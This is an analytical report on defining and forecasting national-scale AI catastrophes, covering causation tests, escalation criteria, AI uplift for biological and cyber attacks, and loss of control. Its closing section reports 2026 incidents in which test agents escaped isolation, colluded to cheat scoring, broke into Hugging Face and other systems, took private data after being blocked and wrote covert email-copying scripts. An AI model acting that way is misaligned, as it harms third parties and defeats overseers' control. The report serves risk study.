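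One likely reason for the narrow wording is that programming help is among the most common uses of AI models, and someone who asks a model to find a software flaw may want to fix it. That is a fair reason to limit a developer's duties, but forecasters should not use the same limit. People directing AI tools may well be the most likely source of a catastrophic cyber attack for some years, and the state definition excludes those attacks.

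The blackout also ranks differently on the official national scales. It would be a national-level event in the 2011 US assessment. On the UK scale, the deaths would be moderate but the loss of about £15 billion would be catastrophic, so the attack would be catastrophic overall if the worst dimension sets the rating. If the catastrophic thresholds were scaled to the American population and economy, they would be about 5,100 deaths or $100 billion, and the attack would fall well short. An identical attack could therefore be a national catastrophe in Britain but only a very serious disaster in the United States. That difference seems right for economic losses, because the American economy is about eight times as large, but it is harder to defend for deaths.

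### Deciding whether AI caused the harm

Any definition also needs a rule for attributing harm to AI. Four are worth comparing:

- **Sole cause:** AI produced the harm without any other cause.
- **But-for cause:** the harm would not have happened without AI.
- **Material contribution:** AI played a significant part, whether or not the harm would have happened anyway.
- **Raised probability:** the harm was more likely with AI than without it.

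Anthropic's 2023 policy combined direct causation with a but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the AI. The three states use material contribution but do not define it. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. The sole-cause test would exclude almost every disaster, including all the cases below, because each involves a criminal or another model.

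Suppose a published manual contained the same instructions the model gave the gang, and the gang would have found it within a month. The model was then a but-for cause of the blackout on that date, but not of a blackout happening at all, because one would have happened a month later. The second description of the harm is better for judging a policy, because restricting the model would only have delayed the deaths. The model counts as a cause under the material-contribution test because the gang used it, but the state laws could still exclude the risk because the information was public.

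Raised probability is easier to see with many gangs than with one. Say that 100 gangs attempt such an attack. With only the manual, 20 succeed, and with the model, 25 do. As long as the model never causes an attack to fail that would otherwise have worked, the share of successful attacks that we should attribute to it is

share = (rate with AI − rate without AI) / rate with AI

which here is (25 − 20) / 25, or 20%. Nobody can tell which five attacks the model made possible. A court that asked whether the model was more likely than not to have made the difference would answer no in all 25 cases, because the probability in each is only 20%. The government would still have five more blackouts to deal with. This difference, the marginal contribution, is what a policy on the model could remove.

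Fraud raises a different problem. If thousands of unconnected criminals use AI to write more convincing messages, and five million people lose $4,000 each, the losses total $20 billion, but nobody can say whether a particular victim would have believed a clumsier message. Gomez and colleagues had the same problem with deepfakes and with psychological harm from chatbots, where the but-for question had no answer for a single interaction. Material contribution is no easier to judge, because AI may have invented one criminal's whole story and only corrected another's spelling. AI's effect on total losses is easier to estimate. If losses would have been $12 billion without AI, then AI added $8 billion. Economists could at least try to estimate that baseline from earlier years and from countries where criminals used AI less.

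The fraud is many separate incidents, so even a good estimate of its total losses would not bring it under the state laws, which require a single incident and have no rule for adding incidents together. The working definition of a national catastrophe also excludes these losses because no single actor or failure causes them. Governments should measure them as a chronic risk instead. If one gang ran the whole fraud through one autonomous system, the losses would be a bounded series and should count under the working definition. They might also meet the state definition, which includes theft by false pretense.

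The but-for test works worst when several models are used together. If the gang used one model to find the flaw, another to write the malware and a third to trick an employee into installing it, and the attack needed all three, then each model is a but-for cause of all 60 deaths, and adding up the three developers' totals would give 180. If any two of the models would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so none of them is a but-for cause, even though AI as a whole made the attack possible.

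If the gang had had none of the three models, there would have been no attack, so all 60 deaths are attributable to AI as a whole. An analyst can divide the deaths among the models using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how many deaths each model adds over every order in which the gang might have acquired them. Each model is assigned 20 deaths whether the attack needed all three or any two. This method divides responsibility but does not predict what a policy would do. Restricting one model would save all 60 lives if the attack needed all three models, and none if any two were enough.

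The estimate also depends on what we compare the model with. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI considered whether a harm was "net new" relative to tools available without frontier AI. A developer might instead compare each new model with those already on the market. If every year's models made an attack 20% more likely than the year before, no single release would look alarming, but after five years the attack would be about two and a half times as likely. Stelling and colleagues warn of a similar gradual increase in risk under policies that measure risk relative to competitors. The state laws partly guard against this because their exception for public information requires a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

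For a national estimate, the best test of whether to count an event is still whether AI materially contributed to it. The risk AI adds is best measured by how much it raises the probability of such events, because this avoids blaming AI for attacks that would have happened anyway.

### The case against "directly caused"

In a 2024 critique for Tech Policy Press, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University argued that Anthropic's original definition was an inadequate measure because its test of direct causation misses harms in which AI is an important but indirect cause. For example, AI might set off an international arms race that ends in war, or spread misinformation that slowly destroys trust in democratic institutions. The definition also applied to one model at a time, although several models might together pass a threshold that none would reach alone.

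Kasirzadeh also criticised Anthropic's policy for not explaining why catastrophe should begin at thousands of deaths rather than 10,000 or 100,000. Setting that figure requires a judgement about the value of human life, and a company could argue for a higher one to put its model in a lower risk class. She proposed that international groups of researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers work out and publish reasons for the thresholds.

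Legislators can reply that a law needs a definition people can apply. A developer has to know what it must assess before releasing a model, and a regulator has to be able to show that the developer failed to assess it. If every indirect cause counted, almost any widely used model would count as contributing to some future war or political crisis, and nobody could prove otherwise. Kasirzadeh herself acknowledged the "enormous complexity" of predicting indirect effects far ahead. Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident is hard to apply because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Somebody would have to list all those laws, decide what breaks each one and find signs of a breach in the developer's own data. They call California's two thresholds clear but object that a breach that did documented psychological harm to 10,000 people might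 meet neither.

The reply shows that a legislature should choose some line, but it does not justify choosing 50 deaths rather than 500, and the state laws do not answer that objection. They do partly address the complaint about causation, because "materially contribute" covers many cases that "directly caused" would exclude. California's SB 53 orders the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier developer and frontier model each year, and to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. Oddly, the order does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-casualty figure could stay in place for decades without anybody having to defend it. New York and Illinois take a better approach by requiring regular reports that can recommend changes to any part of their laws.

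### Which incidents governments should escalate

Gomez and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They collected rules for reporting emergencies in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and used them to design a procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. It has eight criteria, which an official would work through roughly in order:

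1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident are we?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a CBRN weapon, did somebody steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, even before anyone suffers harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that officials should assess them together?
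5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Officials then escalate the incident, issue a lower-level alert or discard it. Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten documented or alleged incidents. They escalated five, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, and issued alerts for two. They discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, because AI did not cause the danger, according to the account they used, although it might have helped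 to detect it.

The fourth criterion is the main advance on the state laws. At one point people were using xAI's Grok model to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image would have met a test for a major incident, but the images did meet it when grouped by their common cause. EU rules already require banks to group computer failures in a similar way.

The evidence for the procedure is still thin. It covers only ten incidents, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. One result is also hard to follow. They report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots were severe enough for escalation once officials grouped the incidents, but also that neither reached that level in any single category on a numerical scale. Both scored just below it in several categories, and the procedure has no rule for combining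 those scores.

A national government would have to change the procedure before using it, because an incident normally needs cross-border effects to qualify for escalation, except for the emergencies in the third criterion. Officials might never escalate the gang's blackout if it stayed within one country, whether it killed 60 people or 6,000. The cross-border requirement makes sense for deciding when to call on other governments, but for national use, severe harm within the country should be enough.

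Some harms are ongoing, with no clear beginning or end for officials to report. OpenAI has disclosed that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Officials would be responding constantly if this always triggered an escalation, but they would have no warning of an increase if it never did. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses rise above a set tolerance. Regulators would need developers to agree on what to count and to supply figures continuously, because setting a useful tolerance requires a reliable record of what is normal.

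## Biological, chemical and cyber attacks assisted by AI

Once a government has decided which harms to count, it needs a threat model for each, meaning a detailed account of how the harm could happen. "AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon" is too vague because it leaves out which terrorists, how many people might die, and which part of the plan a new law would interrupt.

### What a threat model has to state

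A usable threat model has seven parts. The table fills them in for two imagined attacks.

| Part | Biological attack | Cyber attack on electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | five extremists, one a trained biologist | a criminal gang |
| Intent | to kill as many people as possible | to extort a ransom |
| AI's contribution | answers technical questions, helps explain failed experiments | finds software flaws, writes malware |
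| Remaining obstacles | materials, equipment, practical skill, secrecy | reaching the control systems, avoiding security staff |
| Target | the population of a large city | one regional power company |
| Scale of harm | from no deaths to many thousands | a blackout of hours or weeks |
| Defences | police, controls on materials, disease surveillance, vaccines | monitoring, backups, manual operation |

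Intent can affect the scale of harm as much as skill does. A gang that wants a ransom has a reason to leave the power grid repairable, while a hostile state with the same malware might not. An account of AI's contribution should cover only what the attackers could not easily have done without it. It is also easy to forget the obstacles that remain. If an attack has four hard stages and AI makes one of them easy, the other three may still stop almost everyone.

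The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US think tank, uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence in *Converging Risks* (2026). Because the terms are multiplied, doubling all three would raise the risk eightfold. FAS thinks AI may affect all three at once.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the closest thing to a template for AI. It divides each route to catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A flowchart shows the steps between them. Policies can act early, for instance by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by making an epidemic less severe.

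Chin also classifies each risk on seven dimensions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether it comes from an AI system's competence or its failure. Biological and cyber attacks get almost identical labels. They differ in who acts, because an AI system could in theory carry out a whole cyber attack by itself. (Attacks that a system starts without authorisation are a form of loss of control.)

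Chin describes both routes as linear, with harm mostly to those directly involved, a description that fits ordinary attacks better than catastrophic ones. Most victims of an epidemic would not be directly involved in the attack, and a blackout that stops water pumps and card payments is a cascade, which Chin elsewhere calls non-linear. Chin also doesn't account for what the attackers could have done without AI, and gives no probabilities.

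### Biological attack

A biological attacker has to choose an agent, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent and release it, all without getting caught. How many people the agent harms depends on whether it spreads and how quickly health authorities respond. AI could change the stages that depend mostly on knowledge, such as planning, design and working out why an experiment failed. A model can also give advice about obtaining materials, doing the lab work and releasing the agent, but a person still has to carry out these physical steps.

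Chin found no credible claims, as of September 2025, that AI models were suggesting new routes to a biological weapon. The question was how much they helped people follow the known ones. The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

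The main outcome was completing the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did. The difference was not significant.

That result is weaker than it sounds because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

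The other measurements suggest a modest benefit. 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

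The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and the wrong materials to ask for, errors that novices were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

The trial is a poor guide to real attacks because some of its conditions were easier than those real attackers would face and others were harder. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would have stopped many of them. But they worked alone for four hours a day, while real attackers could work as a team for years, and they used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

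Developers report on newer models in system cards, the safety documents they publish with a release. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements could be true, since a model might speed up work on known weapons without making new ones possible. Both are the company's own judgements, and neither includes a success rate to compare with the trial's.

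### Why novices are only part of the risk

The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it has little bearing on the "well-resourced" groups in Anthropic's statement. Those groups could add more to the risk of catastrophe than novices, even if AI helps them less.

Suppose 1,000 novices and ten skilled groups each attempt an attack. If each novice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and each skilled group has a 1 in 100 chance, the expected number of successes is 0.01 from the novices and 0.1 from the skilled groups. If AI doubles the novices' chances, it adds 0.01 expected successes. If it raises the skilled groups' chances by only a fifth, it adds 0.02. AI could therefore add more risk by helping experts than by helping novices, even if a trial finds a large effect on novices and a small one on experts.

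Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, which the novices in their trial often couldn't do. They point to recent work in which trained researchers used AI successfully. Experts can also use specialised biological design tools that a novice would hardly know how to use. However, experts may gain less because they already know much of what AI could teach them. The strongest reassurance about skilled groups is that few people with the training want to cause an epidemic, and AI doesn't directly increase their number.

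### What would make the death toll national

Contagion is the most likely way for a biological attack to pass a national threshold. The anthrax letters of 2001, which Chin uses as a precedent, killed five people and infected 17 others, even though the perpetrator had expert knowledge and sophisticated equipment. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so only people exposed to the spores were infected.

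A contagious disease can keep spreading after the attack is over. If it kills 1% of the people it infects, it has to infect 100,000 to reach the UK's catastrophic level of 1,000 deaths. An outbreak of 100 cases that doubles every week would reach that size in about ten weeks. How quickly health authorities slow it in that time could affect the final death toll more than anything the attackers learned from an AI model. Most plots would probably fail much earlier, because the group could not produce a working agent or the police found them first.

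Chemical weapons can't spread from person to person as an infection can, so the number of victims depends on how much the attackers make and how many people they expose. AI could supply some of the chemical knowledge but not the materials, and making poison in large amounts is dangerous and hard to hide. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production site, yet its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 15 people. An attack that killed more than 1,000 would need a much larger quantity or a far more effective release. AI therefore seems less likely to turn a chemical plot into a national catastrophe than a biological one, though it could still help cause a local disaster.

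### Cyber attack and the test ranges

A cyber attacker has to find a way into a network, take control of more of it, reach critical systems and disrupt them for long enough to do serious harm. Nearly all of this happens in software, so AI could help at every stage or do the work itself. The physical part comes mostly at the end, when equipment is damaged and crews have to repair it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an Anthropic model became the first to complete it in April 2026. The second range,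 Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved it. The table also draws on AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

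| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, and 3 of 10 in a later report |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | none |
| | GPT-5.5 | none in the first report |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
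| | GPT-6 Astra | every run it finished |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, three completions are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck. Twelve completions in twelve attempts is a much firmer result, and implies a true success rate of at least about 74%.

According to Engadget, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports a similar jump between generations in a separate test, where GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved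 34.

### From a test range to a national disaster

None of the three ranges had people defending it, and on The Last Ones, models were not penalised for setting off alarms. In a real company, an alarm might lead staff to disconnect the affected machines within minutes. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the Zero Energy result was no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But many organisations have no such team, and Haigh added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

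AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what an attacker could do with a stolen model, or with one whose safeguards had failed, rather than what an ordinary customer can do.

Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company with sensitive research, so a model can complete it without damaging anything physical. Cooling Tower is closer to an attack on a power station or waterworks. Software can destroy equipment. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Building it took expert teams, probably working for states. If AI made that expertise easy to obtain, more groups could attempt physical damage, which takes longer to fix than deleted data.

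Most cyber attacks that passed a national threshold would do so through their cost rather than their death toll, so recovery time is crucial. The UK's threshold of £10 billion and the equivalent $100 billion for the United States each equal about 1.2 days of national output. To cost that much, an attack would have to stop half the economy for about two and a half days, or a region producing a tenth of it for 12 days. The stoppage would have to last longer if businesses later made up some of the lost work.

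Attackers have so far struggled to keep services down for that long. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. In a longer blackout, the damage would grow faster than the length of the outage, because phone masts and water pumps run out of backup power, then hospitals and shops begin to fail, and repair crews can't communicate or buy fuel. Even if a power company recovered from the original attack on schedule, its suppliers might not.

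The UK government also rates a cyber attack on the water supply well below a general failure of it, perhaps because officials expect an attack to affect fewer places or end sooner. Banks can usually halt payments and restore their records from backups, so a cyber attack on them would become a national disaster only if people could not use their money for weeks or stopped trusting their balances.

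An attack on shared software could cross the threshold without a long outage at any one site, because one flaw can affect thousands of organisations at once. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion, by the US government's estimate. That loss would have been slightly below the UK's catastrophic level even if all of it had fallen on Britain. A similar attack through more widely used software could well exceed that level.

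### More attempts or worse attacks

One view is that AI mainly increases the number of cyber attacks. According to the NCSC's annual report, quoted in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale". Attackers still use familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated systems. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. Of these, 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. Prime Minister Andy Burnham later said that November had brought more attacks than the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. He gave no figures, and AI may not account for the whole increase.

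The competing view is that AI makes the worst attacks worse. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that on Zero Energy the two OpenAI models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen before. A model that can discover new weaknesses could find one in a system that a whole country depends on. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI and the internet company Cloudflare warned that advances in AI could undermine the encryption that protects much of the internet. Breaking that encryption would expose well-run organisations as well as careless ones.

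The two views imply different probabilities of catastrophe. If each of the NCSC's 80 nationally significant incidents had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a national catastrophe, the annual probability of catastrophe would be about 0.8%. If AI doubled the number of incidents and changed nothing else, that probability would rise to 1.6%. If the number stayed at 80 but the chance per incident rose to one in 2,500, it would be about 3%.

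Doubling the number of incidents may not double the risk, though. If the extra 80 come from amateurs, and only one in 100,000 of their attacks would be catastrophic, the annual probability of catastrophe rises from 0.8% to about 0.9%. A surge in attacks is therefore weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is rising unless we know who is behind the attacks and how serious they are.

The 2026 evidence on cyber attacks supports both views, but the Zero Energy result makes it hard to argue that AI only multiplies ordinary attacks. For biological attacks, the novice trial is mainly evidence about the number of capable attackers. The worst case depends more on what skilled groups can do with AI, and there is much less public evidence about that.

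### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, as FAS points out. AISI reports that its engineers tried several models on their own research platform, and each found problems worth fixing. At $168 a run, even a small company could afford to have a model attack its network every month. Owners also have advantages over intruders, such as access to the source code and permission to look everywhere.

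Defenders could gain an advantage over attackers if they get the best models first. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. During that gap, developers can give trusted defenders access while using safeguards to restrict everyone else. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, and AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in capability on the same schedule.

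Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it before somebody exploits it. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but some power and water companies still run equipment that wasn't designed to connect to the internet and may be difficult to update. A government has to worry about all of these companies because an attacker needs only one. AI may therefore make most organisations safer but still raise the risk of a national disaster, if the organisations everyone else depends on are the slowest to improve. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC said it expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

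Defenders against biological attacks face a longer delay. AI might help scientists design a vaccine in days, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. Physical work slows defenders as well as attackers, and a contagious disease keeps spreading in the meantime. That makes prevention more important, but some safeguards may not last. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous data before training an open-weight protein model was effective, but that users might be able to restore the missing capabilities by training the model further.

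## Loss of control, seizure of power and slow-building harm

A biological or cyber attack begins with someone who wants to do harm, but an AI system could also cause a disaster that nobody wanted if people lost the ability to direct or stop it. AI could also help a small group take over a government without killing anyone, or slowly make a country poorer and harder to govern. These harms are more difficult to count than the victims of an attack, and whether they all belong in the same category is debatable.

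### Degrees of loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether people can get control back. The EU's code of practice covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a model that ignored a single instruction. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by 30 countries, covers only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions, found no consensus, and proposed their own scale.

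The scale has two dimensions, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI system and the harm it has set off. If a system released a virus, people might switch the system off within an hour, but the epidemic would continue.

Stix and colleagues use the two dimensions to distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A deviation does some harm but is easy to contain, as when a coding system deleted a company's database after users told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and work at hospitals and ports slows severely before people take the system offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, and the main example is extinction.

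Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, which is the 2011 US threshold for a cyber attack on data, adjusted for inflation. They do not consider anything below that line to be loss of control.

To see where published scenarios fall, they reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept only passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage, either from research on a similar disaster or with their own rough calculation. Eight of the 12 are bounded, including two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war. The other four end in human extinction.

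The chart of these scenarios has one axis for severity and one for persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so every point lies on the diagonal and the second axis adds no information. They defend the choice by arguing that disasters which take longer to stop tend to cost more. That is often true of blackouts and recessions, but the exceptions matter a great deal for AI. A trading system might lose $50 billion in an afternoon before its owners switched it off for good. Another system might copy itself onto thousands of computers and steal $1 million a month for years because nobody could find all the copies. The first would score much higher on persistence, even though it was stopped the same day.

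The $1.4 billion threshold is also far too low to mark a catastrophe. The UK's catastrophic level, scaled to the American economy, is about $100 billion, or 70 times as much. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, which would be a catastrophe for Britain but not for the United States. The chart stops at $550 trillion, so the bounded category covers everything from a bad hurricane to near-extinction. A government would learn very little from a forecast that gave this category a 5% chance.

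None of the 12 scenarios fell below the line, and Stix and colleagues infer that people don't use "loss of control" for minor incidents. But people who write scenarios about AI tend to choose dramatic ones. The last filter may also select for dramatic scenarios, since it keeps only outcomes with a calculable cost, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of extinction is unusually easy to calculate. The 12 scenarios are evidence of what researchers worry about, but not of how often small failures happen or grow.

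Stix and colleagues give no numerical probabilities, but they argue that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat eventually. They expect competition to push companies and governments to give AI systems more access, and even a well-designed system can malfunction. This is plausible, but without a time frame, a government can't use it to plan for the next five years. Their practical suggestion that officials examine what a system is used for, what it can reach and what it has permission to do is more useful. Officials can check all of that now, even though researchers disagree about which capabilities make a model dangerous.

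### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into part of the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. (An agent is a model that can carry out a task by taking actions on a computer.) OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got onto the internet anyway, exchanged messages, and searched outside platforms, including Hugging Face, for answers to the test.

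OpenAI reported in its full technical account that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

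Three outside investigators, from the model-testing organisation METR and from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying why the agents had done this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, published a summary under the same title. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, their most common motive was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the damage, so the figures on harm come only from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

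Other developers and governments reported smaller cases. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. In one, a model reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. India's cyber security agency announced in October that models under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that none of the victims had noticed.

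Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public list had by then reached 19 incidents, with two of the newest rated critical. In one, a model assigned to find public information got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. In the other, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after the site blocked its first attempt.

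### From a break-in to a national catastrophe

The reported harm is tiny by national standards. Even if the July attack cost $50 million in all, that would be 0.05% of the $100 billion threshold for the United States. The attack would count as a deviation on Apollo's scale, but it was clearly loss of control under the EU definition, because OpenAI had not been able to direct its models reliably.

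Calling the attack a "deviation" also understates how hard it was to stop. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI removed the agents' access after they caused an outage in early July, but a day after the tests resumed, the agents had built a new message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July.

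Once OpenAI knew, it could end the tests, because it was running the models itself. It would be much harder to stop a system that had spread to machines in many countries, or one that hospitals could not work without. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because these contained real attack code. The company had to use an open-weight model instead. A similar delay in a national emergency could add to the harm, and a law that required stricter safeguards without an exception for defenders might cause such a delay.

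The incidents are least informative about what agents would do with access to critical systems. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent that attacked the company "wasn't trying to break things". An agent looking for test answers has no reason to cause a blackout, but an agent running part of a power grid could cause one while pursuing an equally narrow goal, for example by disabling a safety alarm that kept interrupting its work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times summit that such incidents "could easily occur in financial markets". Several American banks are reportedly already limiting what their agents can access.

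OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one. A sceptic can reply that the test was strange. OpenAI had asked the models to hack, had switched off safeguards that its customers' models have, and had set tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

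This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot, but it is less reassuring about the developers, who need to keep running such tests on their most capable models. Customers also give agents this sort of work every day, since the task that ended with 147,451 rows of private data was to find public information.

Counts of incidents are a poor guide to whether the danger is growing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded about 340 loss-of-control incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, just above its previous peak in March. Yet METR had documented only 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Incidents also vary in severity. Some involve stolen data, while in one that OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly but never ran them.

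OpenAI acknowledged that there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Developers also find incidents late. OpenAI discovered three of four cases from June only in August or September. A rise in the number of known incidents could simply mean that people are using more agents or that companies are looking harder.

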